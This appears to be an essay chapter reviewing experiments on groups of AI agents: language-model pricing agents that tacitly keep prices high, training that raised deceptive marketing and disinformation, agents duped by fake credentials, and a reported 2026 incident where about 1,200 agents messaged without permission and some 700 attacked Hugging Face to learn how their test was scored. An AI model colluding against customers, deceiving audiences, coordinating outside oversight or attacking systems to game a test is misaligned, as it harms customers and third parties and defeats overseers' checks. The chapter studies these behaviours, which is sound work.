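If the firms charge p and r, the first one sells 100 × A/(A + B + 1) units, where A is e^((2 − p)/0.25), B is e^((2 − r)/0.25), and the 1 represents customers who buy from neither. Each unit costs 1 to make. If both firms charge 1.92, each earns about 34 a round. If one of them cuts its price to 1.65, it earns about 41 and the other about 20. If both charge the competitive price of 1.47, each earns about 22. A firm that cuts its price therefore gains about 7 for one round, then loses nearly 12 in each round of the price war that follows.

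Both sets of instructions led to prices above 1.47. The version that stressed profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the maximum. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds of some of the other runs.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that low prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
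| GPT-4, same reminder, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told to protect profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Fish and colleagues added the GPT-5.2 runs in February 2026, two years after the first runs, so the effect isn't limited to one old model. They also found the effect when demand varied at random and when one firm's product was better than the other's.

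To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers read the models' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound runs to an early round, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, and erasing the old notes may also have affected prices. Still, the results show that what the models wrote about price wars influenced what they charged.

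The evidence that the models punished each other is weaker. When one firm's price fell by 0.10, a competitor with the profitability instructions lowered its next price by about 0.01, and one with the other instructions by about 0.002. These responses seem too small to deter a firm that had calculated whether a price cut would be profitable. Fish and colleagues also measured responses to price changes that arose during ordinary runs, whereas Calvano and colleagues used a stricter test, forcing a Q-learning program to cut its price and watching the price recover. The language models clearly tended towards high prices, and this tendency was probably self-correcting, but the evidence for self-correction is stronger for the Q-learning programs.

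Merchants could all be honest even if their AI models collude. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it said no. Two merchants could ask the same question, believe the answer, tell their models to make money, and end up overcharging all their customers. The models would be doing what their owners asked, as in the ten-firm example, but here the owners gain at their customers' expense.

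### How easily the high price breaks down

Later experiments have qualified this result without overturning it. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) extends it to firms that sell several products and choose quantities instead of prices, and reports that the models divided up the market between them, again without being told to.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a patient agent, which valued a pound in the next round at 95 pence, with one that cared only about the current round. The patient agent wrote about avoiding price wars, while the other planned to undercut it. Such differences in patience can make high prices hard to sustain, as theory predicts. In the example above, a firm that ignores the future considers only the gain of 7.

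This seems to conflict with the third row of the table, where telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit made no difference. But in that experiment both firms had the same mild instruction, and it apparently backfired, because the models' notes mentioned price wars more often than before. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have led the models to consider it more. An owner who wants a less collusive agent can't assume that an instruction that sounds sensible will work.

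Wording mattered even more in auctions. When two models bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, competition should push their bids up to its full value and leave them no profit. Models reminded that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the value, and each kept an average of 11.5% of the value as profit. The collusion almost disappeared when models were instead reminded that higher bids win more often, and each kept an average of 0.6%.

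Giving agents different instructions can also push prices down. When a model with the profitability instructions faced one with the undercutting reminder, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the reminder earned more. An owner who wants to earn more than her competitor therefore has a reason to choose the undercutter. If every owner did that, prices would fall, though not to the competitive level. This partly supports Drexler's view that collusion among AI systems is fragile, but none of these differences between agents restored full competition in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

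### Winning customers and votes

Pricing agents can harm customers by competing too little. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested whether competing hard can also cause harm. Small language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Other language models played the audience and chose between rival messages. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning messages.

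| Contest | Gain in success | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6% |

The writers had instructions to stay truthful, but training weakened the effect of those instructions even though they remained in place. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's gap between measured and real success, because the training rewarded winning but not accuracy.

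The percentages are relative increases, so the large increase for social media may partly reflect a low starting point. The audience was also artificial, and real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description. It is also unclear how much of the damage came from competition, since a single writer with no rivals, trained to please the same audience, might have learned to exaggerate too. El and Zou found a tendency towards deception. To show that the system restores this tendency after it is removed, they would have had to retrain the writers to be honest, put them back into the contest and see whether the deception returned.

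Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acting for customers looked for businesses that met their needs, and agents acting for businesses made them offers. With ideal search results, the best models found nearly the best deals available. But they strongly preferred the first acceptable offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. Some models also fell for manipulation, such as fake credentials, and sent their customers' money to dishonest sellers.

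A preference that all the buyers share doesn't cancel out, unlike the independent errors that Hadfield and Koh consider. Sellers in such a market would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of on what they sell, so the whole market would shift towards speed although no customer had asked for it. That would be a tendency in the simplest sense, and different buying software could end it, because nothing in the experiment would restore the old preference.

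### An economy built to solve problems

In these markets the group's behaviour was a side effect, but in *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) set out to produce useful group behaviour from payments alone, an idea they trace to Hayek. Their agents all run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions, which describe when to act and what to do. Each agent also has some money and a fixed bid.

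At each step of a problem, the agents that consider themselves suited to that step bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward for solving the problem. Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and gets 5 from the solver, the solver gets 8 from the checker, and the checker gets the 10, so their profits are 3, 3 and 2. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8 while the other two still make 3 each. But a checker that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt, which leaves the solver without a buyer. Rewards at the end of the chain therefore gradually reach the agents that did useful work at the start.

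Between problems, every agent pays rent. The system removes agents that are in debt and replaces them with new ones, some of which are altered copies of rich agents and others corrected versions of bankrupt ones. Each new agent bids slightly more than its highest competitor, so it gets at least one chance to act.

On a set of school mathematics competition problems, agents that could write only short answers began at 15.9% and reached 57.0% in their best run, which is the headline result. The average was 43.9%, well below the 51.9% that the same model scored working alone without those limits.

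On questions about company finances, the economy again did better on average than a single agent, even though each of its members could use only one of four tools. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all four tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
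| Without altered copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of bankrupt agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered scores by 4.5 points on average, while removing either source of new agents lowered them by 19 points or more. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from selecting and rewriting agents, and less from the trade the system is named after.

One result bears on Drexler's disagreement with Ngo about specialists. Qi and colleagues added a generalist agent, which could use every tool, to the finance economy. Its descendants multiplied for a while, then dwindled to one, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight members each. The specialists had developed more specific instructions for narrow jobs, whereas the generalist had accumulated a long list of vague ones. But all the agents ran on the same model, so this is evidence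 for specialised roles, not for separately built specialised systems.

This economy has an as-if goal, because we can predict a good deal about which agents survive by assuming that it changes so as to earn more reward. The researchers chose that goal when they decided what to reward, much as breeders choose what to breed for. The goal also depends on the selection process. Qi and colleagues switched off payments, bankruptcies and new agents during the final tests, and a population frozen like that would keep behaving the same way even if the rewards changed.

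### Loans and elections among six agents

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied what AI agents do when they can trade but have no instructions about how or why. They ran 24 simulations, each with six identical agents based on either GPT or DeepSeek models, for 25 simulated days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a small amount each time it ran its model, and was permanently out when it reached zero. Each day there were three computer security puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them. Agents could talk, vote and give each other energy. Their instructions were to survive, with no mention of lending, bargaining or sharing.

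In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers of energy, including 18 loans. Of 34 transfers to agents with too little energy to cover the next day's charge, 32 were large enough to cover it. In another world, with no puzzles to solve, the agents sent 76 public messages and transferred nothing. Zhang and Shang take this to mean that exchange needs productive work, but one world is very little evidence, and 2 of the 12 worlds with work had no transfers either.

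Zhang and Shang also varied what an election decided. In half of the main worlds, the winner assigned the puzzles. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and a computer assigned the puzzles at random. Inequality was higher when the winner had power, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 (everyone equal) to 1. Winners gave themselves more of the work, but there were also fewer days when nobody got any, and the longest period an agent went without work was shorter. The inequality result only just met the standard they had set in advance, although its direction was the same for both kinds of model.

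Deleting the instruction to survive changed little, but making energy worthless changed much more. In four worlds where agents could no longer run out of energy, transfers fell from 41 to 1, while promises of access to puzzles rose from 9 to 36. Zhang and Shang conclude that the agents shifted from helping each other survive to competing for work. Their figures for each model suggest that no single model clearly made this shift, since nearly all the lost transfers were in the two GPT worlds and all the extra promises were in the two DeepSeek worlds.

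The agents made loans and held elections using accounts, a way to pay and a ballot that the researchers had supplied, and the models had already read a great deal about how people use such things. One agent won an election after promising a task to a supporter, then gave the work to others and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". The model had plenty of examples of this kind of politics to draw on.

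These economies were also failing. The 12 main worlds started with a total of 2,736 units of energy and produced only 944 more, so their members mostly lived on what they had been given. The worlds tended to become unequal when one member controlled the work. Nobody evened out the balances halfway through, so it is unknown whether the gap would have reopened.

### Many copies with one motive

The largest group of this kind formed by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents that were supposed to work separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages without permission (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

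About 95% of the attackers were copies of one model, they faced the same kind of test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Copies with the same motive and the same obstacle would look for the same way around it even if they had no common purpose, so their behavior doesn't show that the group itself wanted to cheat.

A shared motive doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, but they had often decided that their own chances were already poor. At least one agent that still expected to pass abandoned a risky experiment. Many agents accepted assignments from a few coordinators, and the work continued when one coordinator handed its notes to another agent with more time left. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain settings.

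The most plausible reading is that the aim came from the individual agents, and that messages and assignments turned it into something the group could pursue together. That is closer to a company than to a market, and closer to a represented goal than anything in the pricing experiments. A better test would have been to give some members a good reason to stop, and see whether they kept working for the others. (METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records and warned that they made mistakes, so the details of who did what, and why, are less certain than the overall picture.)

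### From a few agents to an economy

Some of these results would probably change in a larger market. The main pricing experiments had two firms, and no third could enter. Under the same demand formula, if a newcomer charged 1.65 while the two established firms stayed at 1.92, it would earn about 34 a round and they would earn about 16 each. High prices attract such newcomers unless something keeps them out. Customers, owners and regulators also took no action in these experiments, but in a real market they would complain, change suppliers or sue.

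Short experiments can also miss slow changes. Over 25 generations, the most successful mutant in the example based on Ely and Szentes's model would increase its share only from 1% to about 1.13%, too small a change to notice among six agents. Rare events are easy to miss too. If one economy in a hundred collapsed, an experiment with 24 economies would have a 79% chance of including no collapses.

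The agents also did not control anything people need. Researchers paid for the electricity and could end a run at any time, so these experiments could not show whether an economy of machines would resist being shut down or outbid people for land. Two shops or six puzzle-solvers are too few to form a self-sufficient network like Critch's production web.

Small experiments can also understate problems. Fish and colleagues let their models communicate only through prices, and they cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which models that could talk to each other did so to collude.

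Evidence from real markets is still scarce, but some of it points the same way. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred this from sudden changes in how stations set their prices.
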